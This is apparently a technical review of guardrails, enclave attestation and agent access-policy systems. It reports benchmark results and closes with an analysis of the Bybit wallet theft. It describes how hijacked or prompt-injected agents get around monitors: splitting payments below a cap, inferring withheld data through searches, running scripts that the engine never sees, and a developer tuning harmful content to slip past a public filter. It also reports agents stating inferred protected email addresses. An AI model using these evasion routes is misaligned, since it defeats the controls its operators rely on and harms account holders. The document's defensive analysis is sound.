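| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the answer (Loki test) | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing the attestation takes another 98 milliseconds, and the user's check takes 5. The percentages are rough because times varied widely between answers. Few people would notice the extra second in a chat, but they would notice the wait for Loki, which takes 16 seconds even without an enclave.

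The server for the enclave costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the memory a Nitro enclave needs to hold the whole guardrail runtime, including a Linux kernel. A developer who already rents a larger server would pay less extra. Neither the delay nor the price is a serious objection for a business that handles other people's money.

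### How much unsafe content passes

The more serious objection concerns the guardrails' accuracy, which Jin and colleagues also measured. In the table, precision is the share of items given a label that were labeled correctly, and recall is the share of items deserving a label that received it.

| Guardrail | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 |
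| Loki | Non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Loki | Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Of 100 unsafe items, Llama Guard 3 catches 54 and lets 46 through. For every 54 it catches, it also flags about 38 safe items. Each of the 46 it misses still gets a valid proof, with the right measurement, a good signature and a matching hash, because the guardrail did run. Nothing in the attestation report distinguishes these items from the safe ones that passed.

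The test items came from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that researchers commonly use to test filters on users' requests. The filter missed 46 unsafe requests, but the number of harmful answers could be lower because GPT-5.1 can refuse requests that the filter lets through.

How much should a passed check reassure a user? Suppose a share $b$ of all items is unsafe before filtering. Among the items that pass, the odds of an unsafe one are

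$$\frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-0.54}{0.89} \approx 0.52 \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

so passing the filter roughly halves the odds, provided the error rates carry over from the test. In the test itself, the four Llama Guard figures imply that about 23 per cent of the items were unsafe, and 13 per cent of those that passed still were. If one item in 100 were unsafe to begin with, about one in 190 would be afterwards. With the attestation, a user can count on getting this reduction, but the attestation doesn't make it any larger.

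Loki has the opposite weakness. It catches 81 of 100 non-factual items but also rejects 39 of 100 correct ones. Its verdicts also depend on what a web search returns at the time of the check, which an enclave cannot control.

*Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe*, Sahara AI's blog post about the system, acknowledges that a guardrail can run and still let unsafe output through. But it is too optimistic in calling what remains "a much narrower problem", namely jailbreaking, in which someone words a message to get past a model's safeguards. Jin and colleagues took their test items from an existing collection and tailored none of them to defeat Llama Guard 3, yet it missed 46 per cent of the unsafe ones.

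### Newer guardrails are better, but still miss a lot

Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and later tests confirm that it is weak. In *RealGuard* (2026), it caught 63 per cent of harmful requests and 54 per cent of harmful answers. Its F1 score on answers, which combines precision and recall, was 65 out of 100. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a newer guardrail of the same size, scored 81.

Developers report somewhat higher F1 scores for their own models. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports an average of 83.6 over six sets of answers for a model with a tenth of Llama Guard 3's parameters. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Alibaba's AAIG team, 2026) reports 85.7 over seven sets, compared with 72.8 for Llama Guard 3, but at least two of the seven come from benchmarks whose data also went into the new model's training. If precision and recall are equal, a filter with an F1 of 84 lets through 16 of every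 100 unsafe answers.

A good average score can also hide a basic fault. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their model on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe. The model classified both answers correctly in only 13.9 per cent of the pairs, because its verdicts depended largely on the question. In its training data, 98 per cent of the unsafe answers were unsafe from the very start, so training did little to teach it to read the answers. Its average F1 was still a respectable 72.8. Lenin and colleagues corrected the fault with 106,043 further examples, but an enclave would have attested the faulty version too.

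The scores are uncertain because they differ widely between studies. For Llama Guard 3 on unsafe content in ToxicChat, Jin and colleagues measured an F1 of 56, the Alibaba team measured 48, and Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, measured 30. The best of the fifteen guardrails in the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* comparison scored 61. The choice of labels may explain part of the disagreement. In *Opir* (2026), Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 57 on ToxicChat's safe/unsafe task and 80 on its toxicity task, both averaged over the two classes.

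### Ways around a guardrail that is running

Users can verify the guardrail only because it is public, which also allows a dishonest developer to study it and find what it lets through. Scores from fixed test sets are weak evidence of how well the filter would stop such a developer. Oblakov and colleagues state that they did not test attacks adapted to their released model. Keeping the filter secret would make it harder to study, but users could not then know what the attested program does.

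The private agent is another weak point because it enters the enclave after the measurement. If it exploits a bug in the wrapper or runs its own commands alongside it, it can bypass the guardrail while the measurement stays correct. In *ClawGuard*, a post releasing the software as a research prototype, Jin says the assurance depends on "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to supply only text prompts. This would exclude agents that include private code, and it may not be enough for an agent like OpenClaw, because a prompt can direct it to use tools. The wrapper must also keep those tools away from the guardrail. Jin lists stronger limits on execution as future work. Omega runs agents and the policy engine at different privilege levels for the same reason.

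The experiments also relied on outside services for the most important judgements. GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 both ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The measurement therefore covered the code that sends a message to OpenRouter and acts on the verdict, but not the classifier itself. Checking OpenRouter's certificate would show that the wrapper had reached the real OpenRouter, but not which model produced the verdict, and anyone in control of OpenRouter could answer "safe" every time. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

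This last gap looks fixable. Some recent guardrails have under a billion parameters and may be small enough to run inside the enclave, where the measurement could cover the model too. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which has 0.6 billion parameters, took a median of 14 milliseconds per check in its developers' tests. It would still make mistakes, since across all the benchmarks in those tests it missed 16 per cent of harmful content and flagged 27 per cent of harmless content.

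### Can a community agree on the best guardrail?

To address these risks, Jin and colleagues say users should demand proof of a "best-practice" open-source guardrail and wrapper. They expect a community to set the standard through research, shared benchmarks and red-teaming (attempts to defeat a system to find its flaws), since most users can't judge a guardrail's code.

A community could rule out weak guardrails. Llama Guard 3's exact scores differ across the 2026 comparisons, but it consistently ranks well behind the leaders, so an informed user could already reject a proof that names it.

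Choosing the best guardrail is much harder. *Opir* compares eleven guardrails on twelve data sets, and none scores highest on more than four. Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard has the highest average, 80.6, just ahead of the largest Opir model at 80.5, yet the paper's conclusion ranks Opir first. Oblakov and colleagues disclose that their model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, comes third out of 35 on their benchmarks but fifth without the three test sets they built, and that at least 27 per cent of one of those sets overlaps with the model's training data. A standard still needs testers who don't sell guardrails, using data that developers have never seen.

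Independent testing would not settle what counts as unsafe, either. *Opir* acknowledges that safety labels depend on policy and can be subjective, especially for educational discussion of dangerous topics or quotations of harmful content. A school and a security company could reasonably want different filters. Any standard would also need maintenance. Every update to a guardrail inside the wrapper changes the measurement, so somebody has to publish the new value and withdraw the old one.

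Another option is to attest the safety test itself. Jin and colleagues mention earlier work on "attestable audits", which prove that the model a user is talking to has passed a given safety audit. They prefer their own approach because developers can adopt an already tested guardrail without repeating a full audit. A signed test score would still be useful because it would give users an error rate along with the proof, though that rate would hold only for content like that in the test.

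For agents, the standard would have to cover actions as well as text. HaloGuard 2.0 does not cover tool calls unless they appear in the text of a response. Used alone, it could pass a confirmation message while the agent sends the payment to the wrong account.

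## Permitted tool calls that still cause harm: tests of agent access policies

A policy engine that checks tool calls can stop a payment to the wrong account even when a text filter misses it. An agent can still do harm with calls that the rules permit. It can infer a hidden fact from answers it is allowed to receive, or split one large payment into many small ones. A permitted command can also start other programs whose actions do not pass through the engine.

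In 2026, three research groups published systems that address parts of this problem. Their tests show how much harm remains possible when a policy engine works as designed. No group tested its system inside an enclave.

### A boundary that edits replies as well as requests

Companies often give an agent a credential that allows more access than its job requires. An agent that has to summarise one engineering project may be able to read every project in the issue tracker, because the tracker accepts any request made with a valid credential. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified prototype, not the production version that their employer, the software company Redpanda Data, has.

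OBPE is a proxy between the agent and the systems it uses. The proxy holds the credential, so the agent can reach those systems only through it. A permitted call goes through five steps:

1. The platform that runs the agent tells the proxy which agent is calling, so the agent can't pass itself off as another one.
2. A component called a connector translates the call into terms that the rules use, such as "update this issue" or "return these customer records".
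3. The proxy applies the rules, which can refuse the call, hold it for approval or permit it. The data's owner sets the most that any agent may do, and a separate policy for the individual agent can only reduce this.
4. The proxy narrows the request, for example by limiting a search to one team's issues.
5. When the reply comes back, the proxy drops records the agent may not see, removes or masks fields, and blanks out text that looks like a password or key. Only then does the reply reach the language model.

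Editing a tool's reply matters because anything the model has read can turn up later in an answer or another tool call. To edit replies, the proxy needs someone to describe each tool's output. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers had a declared output structure. For the rest, a company would have to write and maintain that description itself, and any field missing from it would be a gap in the policy.

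### Results on mock Jira and ServiceNow systems

To test the prototype, Millstone and colleagues built mock versions of the issue tracker Jira and the IT support platform ServiceNow. They wrote 71 tasks and ran each three times with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change went through. They checked for all three in the logs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the agent had done the task and whether its answer gave away a protected fact in some other form.

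| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same prompt plus OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Protected fact disclosed in any form | 30.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
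| Task fulfilled safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made the agents reveal less protected data in their answers, but the models had usually read the data by then, whereas OBPE stopped them from reading it. The raw percentages somewhat overstate the benefit, because some scenarios had a dozen variants and most had only one. With every scenario weighted equally, OBPE prevented failures in 41 per cent of cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 28 to 55.

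The drop in fulfilled tasks is harder to interpret. OBPE was supposed to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two for approval, so the grader found none of those 12 fulfilled. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to show how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

On 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker and rephrased its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 runs with the prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 with OBPE. This test provides better evidence than Omega's, which used five fixed instructions. But the attacker didn't look for errors in the connectors and didn't know the policy, which an attacker could read if a company published its rules for outsiders to check.

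Millstone and colleagues also tried a model that reviewed the agent's messages, much as a guardrail does. With Claude Sonnet, 58.6 per cent of the runs with this reviewer failed, compared with none under OBPE. Much of this gap comes from how failure was defined, because a reviewer that reads only answers can't keep data from the agent or undo a change.

### Disclosure by inference

In 1,065 runs under OBPE with the full set of protections, four answers contained an exact email address that the proxy had withheld. The agents had inferred the address from the person's name and the domain's usual address format, and sometimes stated it while explaining why they would not disclose it.

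In another run, the agent revealed protected information without stating any email address. It searched the tickets by the hidden email field and reported two matches for "@partner", one for "yara" and one for "singh". The proxy had masked the address in the replies, but the mock system still searched the unmasked address. The logs recorded no failure. Claude Opus 4.8 classified the answer as disclosing a protected fact, while GPT-5, the second grader, classified it as revealing only the existence or type of protected data.

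The graders found a protected fact in 1.6 per cent of answers with the prompt rules and 2.1 per cent with OBPE, while an exact value appeared in only 0.2 per cent. The 1.6 and 2.1 per cent figures are uncertain because the graders agreed much less often about which answers disclosed something than about which did not.

The property that would rule out the ticket counts is noninterference: protected data has no effect on what an observer sees. Write $h$ for the hidden data, $v$ for everything else, and $O(v, h)$ for all that the observer sees. Noninterference requires

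$$O(v, h) = O(v, h') \quad \text{for all } v, h \text{ and } h'$$

so changing the hidden data must never change the view. Removing a field guarantees much less, namely that the value of $h$ does not appear in one particular reply. If the hidden address contains "yara", the count is one. Replace the address with a different one and the count falls to zero, so the observer has learnt something about $h$ from a reply that never contained it.

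This becomes serious when searches are repeated. Each search returns a yes or no, so ten well-chosen searches can single out one person among 1,024 ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). In the 1970s, database researchers showed that individually harmless statistics could together reveal a confidential record.

The guessed addresses are a different problem, although Millstone and colleagues explain them the same way. If the hidden address had been unusual, the agent would have seen the same name and made the same guess. Its answer didn't depend on the hidden field, so even perfect noninterference would have allowed it. The company would have to hide the names or the pattern as well, or accept that a predictable address isn't secret.

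Some systems do achieve noninterference. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) mentions LLMbda, which has machine-checked proofs of noninterference for a formal model of an agent. But useful work often has to depend on protected data. A support agent may need to report how many customers have a fault without seeing who they are, and many legitimate access rules filter records by a field that the agent can't read. A system's designers then have to choose which facts to release. They could round the counts, refuse to report on very small groups, or limit the number of searches. Millstone and colleagues suggest such defences but didn't test them. Hidden data can also affect how long a reply takes, which their threat model excludes.

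### Ten transfers of 900 dollars

A limit on searches depends on the agent's earlier calls, and payments need limits of this kind too. Suppose a policy caps each transfer at 1,000 dollars and a hijacked agent sends ten transfers of 900 dollars. The engine permits each one because it is under the cap. The agent moves 9,000 dollars and could continue until the account is empty, even though the engine applies the policy correctly each time.

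Omega can limit the number of calls, but a rule on the total fits the harm better. If transfer $n$ has amount $a_n$ and takes place at time $t_n$, a limit of 2,000 dollars in any 24 hours requires

$$a_n + \sum_{i<n,\; t_n - t_i < 24\,\text{h}} a_i \le 2{,}000$$

The first transfer brings the total to $900 and the second to $1,800. The third would bring it to $2,700, so the engine blocks it and the seven after it. The loss falls from $9,000 to $1,800.

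Dogwood, Amazon's extension of Cedar, can express this. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's rules can test counts, running totals, whether something happened within a period, and how many different values occurred. A company could use the last of these to limit how many recipients an agent pays in a day. AWS says every existing Cedar policy remains valid in Dogwood, so customers can add such rules to the policies they already have.

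Rules about history can also require one event to happen before another. In an example from AWS, an agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it looked up earlier in the session. This stops payments to account numbers the model made up, but it would not stop a payment to an attacker's account if the agent can look that account up first.

Rules about history in general have the same limitation, because they stop only the sequences that their author thought of. The 24-hour limit still permits 1,800 dollars at once, and an attacker who sends two transfers a day can move the full 9,000 in five days. The rule gives the company useful time to notice, but it won't prevent the loss alone. If the agent can also buy gift cards, the rule has to count those purchases towards the same total. Some harmful sequences have no total to limit. *STAC* (2025) collected 483 working attacks in which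 every call except the last is harmless by itself, and on average 91.2 per cent of them succeeded against the agents it tested.

Counting becomes harder when several agents share a limit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Each may buy one item, so together they buy two while staying within their individual limits. A shared counter prevents this only if the system checks it and reserves the item in one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents can see that one purchase remains, and both can make it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a record of earlier actions and a set of budgets for the whole chain of delegation, kept outside the agents. Zhou and Zhang note that its guarantee assumes the system decides on one request at a time.

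Similarly, if a purchase request times out, the purchase may or may not have gone through. Ordinary software can repeat the request with the same identifier, which lets the shop recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead change its plan after the timeout, for example by splitting the order or using a different tool, so nothing marks the new request as a repeat. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the money or item as possibly spent until the shop confirms what happened.

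### Sapien: a new policy for every task

A policy for a single task can be much tighter than a general limit on payments, which has to allow every payment an agent might properly make. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that produces a separate policy for each request.

In Sapien, a language model writes the policy, and no person needs to check it. Hong and colleagues had objected that a rule written by a language model is only as reliable as the model. Sapien addresses this by showing the policy-writing model only the user's request and the tool documentation. The model finishes the policy before the agent reads any emails or web pages, so a prompt injection hidden in them can't influence the policy, but the model can still misunderstand the request.

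Sapien then compiles the policy into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving from one to another. The current state records how far the task has progressed. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", three states are enough:

| State | Permitted call | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | List the invoices | None |
| Invoices listed | Make a payment | The payee is Acme and the amount comes from the list |
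| Invoice paid | None | |

The engine refuses any call that has no matching entry for the current state. A hijacked agent can't pay before it has read the list, pay another company or invent an amount. It also can't pay twice, so the ten-transfer attack ends after the first transfer, and the engine doesn't need to keep a running total to stop it. In Omega's 125-dollar example, the policy could fix the amount at 125 because the figure is in the user's request. But if someone has altered the amount on the Acme invoice itself, the rule will accept the altered amount.

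An agent that has to forward an invoice and answer a colleague may search the inbox twice, and at first the engine can't match each search to its task. Sapien keeps both interpretations and discards one when a later call fits only the other. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the policy at first permits only fetching the list, and the model writes the rest of the policy after the list is fetched. For conditions that code can't check, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a document, the policy can call a language model for a yes-or-no answer.

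Tiffany and colleagues tested security more strictly than most. They assumed that an attacker controls the agent completely and can fool every model that answers a yes-or-no question. They then checked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They trusted the model that writes the policy, as long as it had seen nothing from the attacker. For comparison, they had a model write a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

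| Benchmark | Models | Attacks per model | Blocked by tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 949 | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks | 1 | 212 | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks | 4 | 40 | 23–35% | 63–85% |

AgentDojo consists of short tasks, and many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so even a plain list of allowed tools stops most of them. The Toolathlon attacks use the tools that the task requires, which makes them the better test of whether permitted calls can do harm. Sapien left about a third of the attacks in the full Toolathlon set possible.

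More than 80 per cent of the successful attacks on AgentDojo did harm through the meaning of some text. One attacker's goal was to change "reject" to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent is supposed to write that file, and no exact rule can distinguish an accurate summary from a false one. Most of the other successful attacks exploited the agent's freedom to read, for instance by making it visit an address the attacker chose.

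A few of these failures were mistakes by the policy-writing model. One policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money. Another misnamed a parameter, which left the real one unrestricted. Vague requests are another weakness. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either, and one of them may be the attacker.

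Sapien rarely stopped agents from completing their tasks. Agents using it completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents without a policy. On the smaller Toolathlon set, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. The main drawback is that tasks take longer. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, and on AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time.

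### ActPlane: what a permitted command does next

In the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues switched off a tool that runs arbitrary Python code. A single call to such a tool can do almost anything, and checking its arguments against a rule would require predicting what the program will do. Coding agents can't work without tools of this kind.

Suppose a rule forbids an agent to commit code (record it in the project's history) before the tests have passed. The engine checks tool calls for the command "git commit". If the agent writes a script containing that command and then runs it, the engine receives two permitted requests, one to write a file and one to run it. The commit happens inside another program, which the engine does not monitor, so complete mediation fails even though every tool call went through the engine.

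*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the Linux kernel. Programs need the kernel to open files, start other programs and connect to the network, so a script can't avoid the check. ActPlane also attaches labels that spread as data moves. When a program reads a file of passwords, it gets a label, and so do the programs it starts and the files it writes. If a labelled program later tries to connect to an outside server, the kernel can block the connection.

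To see what rules developers really want, Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. Language models sorted the 1,361 rules they found, and people checked a sample of 100 statements:

| What enforcement would need | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| A judgement about reasoning or style | 17% |
| The contents of files | 38% |
| A single event, such as one command | 29% |
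| Information from several events | 16% |

Rules that depend on several events are a minority, but 81 per cent of the projects have at least one. "Run the full test suite before committing" is typical. Almost all of these rules leave out details, such as which command runs the tests, so somebody has to fill them in for each project. ActPlane has the agent do this. Rules that an administrator loads before the agent starts take precedence. The agent can add restrictions to them but can't loosen them.

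The main test used 38 of the rules and 190 recorded runs. Some runs broke a rule, either directly, through a script or inside a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77 per cent of the violations. Three methods that watch only tool calls detected 34 to 40 per cent, and almost none of those inside harmless-looking files. When the agent's reaction was also counted, ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8 per cent of runs, compared with 45 to 49 per cent for the other methods. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 runs that followed the rules.

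Much of the benefit came from telling the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply. When ActPlane refused without explanation, it detected nearly as many violations, but the share of correct outcomes fell to 53.7 per cent. The explanation is useful for a cooperative agent that has made a mistake, but a hijacked agent has no reason to follow it.

The protection added little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's work took 1.9 per cent longer, and compiling the Linux kernel, a much heavier load, took 6.5 per cent longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4 per cent.

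A second test used 361 workplace tasks designed to lead an agent into unsafe actions. Without enforcement, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those, or 74 per cent. In the other 28, the harm was in a message, in the contents of a file, or inside another service, such as a database that ActPlane didn't monitor. ActPlane also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it.

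An operating system can monitor more events than a tool-level engine, but it has less information about what they mean. A rule that looks for the program "git" misses a different program that does the same job. A payment appears as a connection to the bank, so a $900 payment is hard to tell from a $90,000 one. ActPlane's strictest response, killing the program, comes after the operation, which is too late to stop a payment. A company would therefore want a tool-level check on the amount and an operating-system check that detects when a script contacts the bank.

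Neither can make up for a service that accepts too much. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that says only "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine and would deliver a message to Bob just as readily. If $E$ is the set of effects that all the credentials and checks together allow, and $P$ the set that the policy allows, the restrictions survive only if

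$$E \subseteq P$$

and a single overly broad credential is enough to break this.

### Why attestation would not change these outcomes

All three systems are designed on the assumption that nobody tampers with the policy engine. An enclave would make that assumption safer on a rented server, but the assumption already held in the tests because every attack came through the agent or its inputs, not the host. Since an enclave could only have kept the engine intact, it would not have prevented the harm that remained.

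If OBPE had run in an enclave, the search for "yara" would still have returned one match. A signed report could prove that the proxy applied the agreed rules and that the count was genuine, but that would make the disclosed information more reliable. The language model guessed the email addresses by reasoning about data it was allowed to see. Ten transfers of 900 dollars would produce ten valid reports, each correctly showing that the amount was below the cap.

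An enclave can help enforce rules that depend on past calls. With a log like Omega's, the policy engine can detect a host that resets the running total. This protects an existing limit, but it can't add the gift cards that the policy's author forgot to include.

Attestation could also strengthen Sapien by letting an outsider verify that the model wrote the policy from the user's request and the tool documentation alone, provided the report covered both inputs and the finished policy. The report could not establish that the policy means the same as the request, so the policy that left the recipient of a payment open would also have had a valid report.

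With ActPlane, the result depends on what runs inside the enclave. If the agent and the kernel run in the same confidential virtual machine, the measurement covers the code that monitors the agent's scripts. If a company puts only the policy engine in an enclave and leaves the agent on an ordinary server, the engine receives only the calls the agent sends it. A script on that server could then commit code or contact the bank without going through the engine, however well the processor protects it.

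## The Bybit theft: valid approvals for a harmful transaction

A policy engine can check every request against a good rule and still permit harm if its information about the request is false. In the costliest example so far, thieves deceived people rather than a policy engine. On 21 February 2025, they took about 1.5 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, mostly in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean government in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Three authorised people had approved the transaction that made the theft possible, using keys that the thieves never obtained.

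### How the attackers swapped the transaction

Bybit kept the ether in a cold wallet, whose signing keys stayed off internet-connected computers. The wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, supplied by a company called Safe. Signers reviewed each transaction on Safe's website and approved it on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds a key and signs with it internally. According to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), the harmful transaction had valid signatures from three of the six authorised signers.

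The attackers broke into Safe, not Bybit. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that a Safe developer downloaded a malicious software project on 4 February. The attackers used the developer's laptop to take over active sessions with Amazon's cloud, which got them past multi-factor authentication. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that, according to the security firm Sygnia, the attackers then altered a JavaScript file in Safe's Amazon cloud storage that every signer's browser loaded. The new code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet or one other address, probably the attackers' own. They put a clean file back two minutes after the theft.

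Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from the altered file what happened each time someone signed:

1. The code saved a copy of the transaction that the signer meant to approve.
2. It replaced the destination, the amount, the type of operation and the attached data.
3. It sent the altered transaction to the signer's wallet for signing.
4. It restored the original transaction and passed it on to the other signers, together with a signature that belonged to the altered one.

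Rivas and colleagues at the security company NCC Group infer that Safe's server accepted signatures that did not match the transactions submitted with them. This inference fits poorly with the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) statement that outside reviewers found no vulnerabilities in the source code of Safe's services. Safe added a check for such mismatches after the theft. The check would have stopped this version of the attack after the first signature, but attackers who controlled the website could have found another way to deceive the signers.

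On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had infected the signers' own devices, as they had in the $50 million theft from Radiant Capital four months earlier. Sygnia later found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Even a clean computer used only for signing, a common recommendation, would have loaded the same malicious file.

### Why three signatures were enough

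| Field | What Safe's website showed | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A contract belonging to the attackers |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegate call |
| Amount | The ether to be moved | 0 |
| Attached data | None needed for a transfer of ether | A call to a function named "transfer" |

In an ordinary call between programs, the called program works on its own data. A delegate call runs the called program's code on the caller's data, so that code can overwrite anything the caller stores. Bybit's wallet stored the address of the program that contained its rules, including the three-signature rule. The attackers' "transfer" function took an address and an amount, just like a real token transfer. But it overwrote the stored address with the address of a program the attackers had written, and moved no tokens.

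From then on, Bybit's wallet ran the attackers' program, which had functions for emptying it. The security company CertiK reports that the attackers took 401,346 ether, about 113,000 tokens linked to ether, and 90 tokens worth one dollar each.

The wallet applied the three-signature rule as written, checking three genuine signatures on the altered transaction before making the delegate call. The rule is a good defence against one dishonest signer or one stolen key, but it gives much less protection when all the signers rely on the same false information. If each signer independently missed a bad transaction with probability $q$, all three would miss it with probability $q^3$, or one time in a thousand for $q = 0.1$. At Bybit the signers' mistakes were not independent, because they all used Safe's website, and Sygnia found the malicious code on every computer that took part in the signing.

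### What the hardware wallets could show

The hardware wallets received the altered transaction, so a careful signer had a chance to notice it. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. The Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times story, says he approved what looked like a routine transfer and learnt half an hour later that the ether was gone. In a livestream that CertiK summarises, Zhou said he had checked the web address and thought the details on Safe's page looked right, but had not checked the transaction on his Ledger hardware wallet.

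Checking the transaction before signing might not have exposed the theft. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed how both transactions would look on another device, the Trezor Model T. It supports EIP-712, a standard for displaying the data to be signed as labelled fields. The fields differed, but most of them were long strings of digits and letters. The most important difference was a 1 instead of a 0 next to "operation". Even a signer who knew that the 1 meant a delegate call could have accepted it, because Bybit had made a legitimate one in January to move a different token. Without EIP-712, signers have to approve data they can't read, a practice called blind signing.

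Ledger says its device could have displayed the word "DELEGATECALL" and the unfamiliar address, which it calls unambiguous red flags. Ledger sells the device, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. An expert would recognize the red flags, but such a warning helps only if the signer reads and understands it.

*Implement EIP-7730 today* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a thorough check in which the signer compares the transaction with what they intended to sign, compares the hash on the computer with the one on the hardware wallet, and repeats both comparisons on a separate computer. This takes several minutes, and Trail of Bits considers it unrealistic for ordinary users. Several minutes is very little for a transfer from a wallet holding over a billion dollars, but Bybit made such transfers regularly, which can lead to approval fatigue. Wallet designers haven't made checking easy either.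 *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, a 2026 paper on wallet signatures, says wallet signing was built for "computational verification, not human interpretation".

### Would a policy engine in an enclave have refused?

The Bybit theft shows that isolating a key keeps it secret but does not stop deceptive requests from reaching it. Bybit had keys in isolated hardware and a rule enforced by software. It had no enclave, no attestation and no policy engine that examined what a transaction would do, so the theft is not an example of an enclave failing.

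A newer kind of custody system puts the signing key and the policy engine in the same enclave. ZeroCopy Systems, which sells one for AI agents, says its enclave signs a transaction only after checking it against the rules, so anyone who wants a signature from that key has to go through the engine. The company lists six types of rule: a maximum value per transaction, a limit on signatures per second, permitted contracts, permitted blockchains, permitted trading hours, and a machine-learning model that scores risk. It also says that changing a rule means rebuilding the enclave image, which changes the measurement.

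If Bybit's wallet had required a signature from an engine of this kind, and the engine had only capped the amount, it would have signed the altered transaction whatever the cap. The transaction moved no ether, and the amount in its fake "transfer" was also zero. The same cap might well have blocked the large, legitimate transfer that Zhou thought he was approving. A running total wouldn't have helped, because the attackers' program controlled the wallet by the time the money left and no longer needed the engine's signature.

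A default-deny rule would have stopped the theft. For a wallet that only sends ether to a set $R$ of Bybit's other wallets, the rule could be

$$\text{permit} \iff \text{operation} = 0 \;\land\; \text{destination} \in R \;\land\; \text{data is empty}$$

The altered transaction fails all three conditions, but a slightly looser rule could have let it through. The attackers' transaction was formally addressed to Bybit's own wallet, and the delegate call was nested inside it, so a list of permitted contracts has to apply to the nested call's destination. A rule that permits any function called "transfer" would have accepted the attackers' fake "transfer" function. To keep making delegate calls like the one in January, Bybit would have had to list the exact contracts allowed to receive them.

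Even the strict rule fails if the engine relies on someone else's description of the transaction. Suppose Safe's website sends the engine a description $D$ and a hash $h$ to sign. The attackers put the intended transfer in $D$ and the hash of the altered transaction in $h$. The engine finds that $D$ satisfies the rule, and signs $h$. Attestation would correctly report that the agreed engine had applied the agreed rule. To prevent this, the engine has to take the full transaction $T$, apply the rule to $T$, and compute

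$$h = \text{Hash}(T)$$

itself. Its signature then can't cover anything that it did not check. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a custody design based on this principle, in which several independent signers each decode the exact bytes. Operations that replace a wallet's program, like the one at Bybit, go through a separate approval process. European payment rules contain a similar idea: the code that authorises a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and becomes invalid if either changes.

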